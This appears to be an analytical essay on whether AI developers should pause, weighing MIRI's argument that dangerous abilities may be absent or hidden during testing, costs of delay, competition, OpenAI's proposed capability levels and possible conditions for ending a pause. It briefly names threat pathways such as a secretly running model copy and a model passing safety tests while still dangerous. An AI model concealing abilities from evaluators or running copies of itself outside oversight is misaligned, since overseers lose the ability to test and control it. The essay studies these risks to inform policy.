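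Engineers normally make things safe by watching them fail and fixing what went wrong. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI argue that the first serious failure of an AI capable of overpowering humanity would leave no chance to fix it, and that every earlier test would have been on a system that lacked that ability. Many researchers reject their near-certainty that such a system would be fatal, but the point about testing requires only that some failures be irreversible and that the dangerous ability be absent, or hidden, during the tests.

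One reply is that delay postpones whatever good the model would do, including finding and repairing the flaws that attackers exploit. OpenAI says that its security work this summer brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and that work included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it meant to release. Normally a decision-maker would weigh the harm from delay against the risk avoided. With an unspecified threat there is no agreed estimate of the risk, so the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. MIRI places it on those who want to proceed, but in practice most developers proceed unless somebody can point to a particular danger.

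A second reply is that a company holding back alone can lose ground to its rivals. OpenAI argues this, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), and Anthropic makes much the same argument. This is a serious objection to a lone pause, and MIRI largely accepts it, which is why MIRI asks for an international agreement. But the objection doesn't make an untested model any safer. A company can reasonably conclude that stopping alone would achieve little, and should then say that it is going ahead without adequate evidence.

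In a post of 29 November, OpenAI proposes that developers agree on shared limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each successive level. At the first level, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety rules for advanced AI* (2026), the question would be whether people can monitor what a system does. OpenAI suggests identifying the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity can be measured without a list of dangers, but it doesn't show which dangers have arrived, so OpenAI would combine it with other tests. The proposal doesn't yet specify where the first level lies, what would count as passing or who would check.

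Anthropic isn't releasing Model 2, but its staff use it, and Axios reported that the company wasn't slowing development broadly. At least five of the eight pathways, from neglected safety research to a secretly running copy, take place inside the developer, so withholding a model from the public doesn't address them. A pause meant to do so would have to cover internal use, and perhaps training as well.

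A pause also needs a condition for ending it. "We will wait until it is safe" is as hard to test as "our safeguards prevent superhuman persuasion", and a company that makes this promise will probably resume when it runs out of patience. It could instead commit to resuming only when its safeguards stop 95% of reserved scenarios from two outside groups, the Good-Turing estimate from a fresh search is below 2%, and unannounced drills meet their time limits. MIRI could fairly object that a model much more capable than the people writing the scenarios might pass all three tests and still be dangerous. Nobody has yet proposed a testable condition for such a model.
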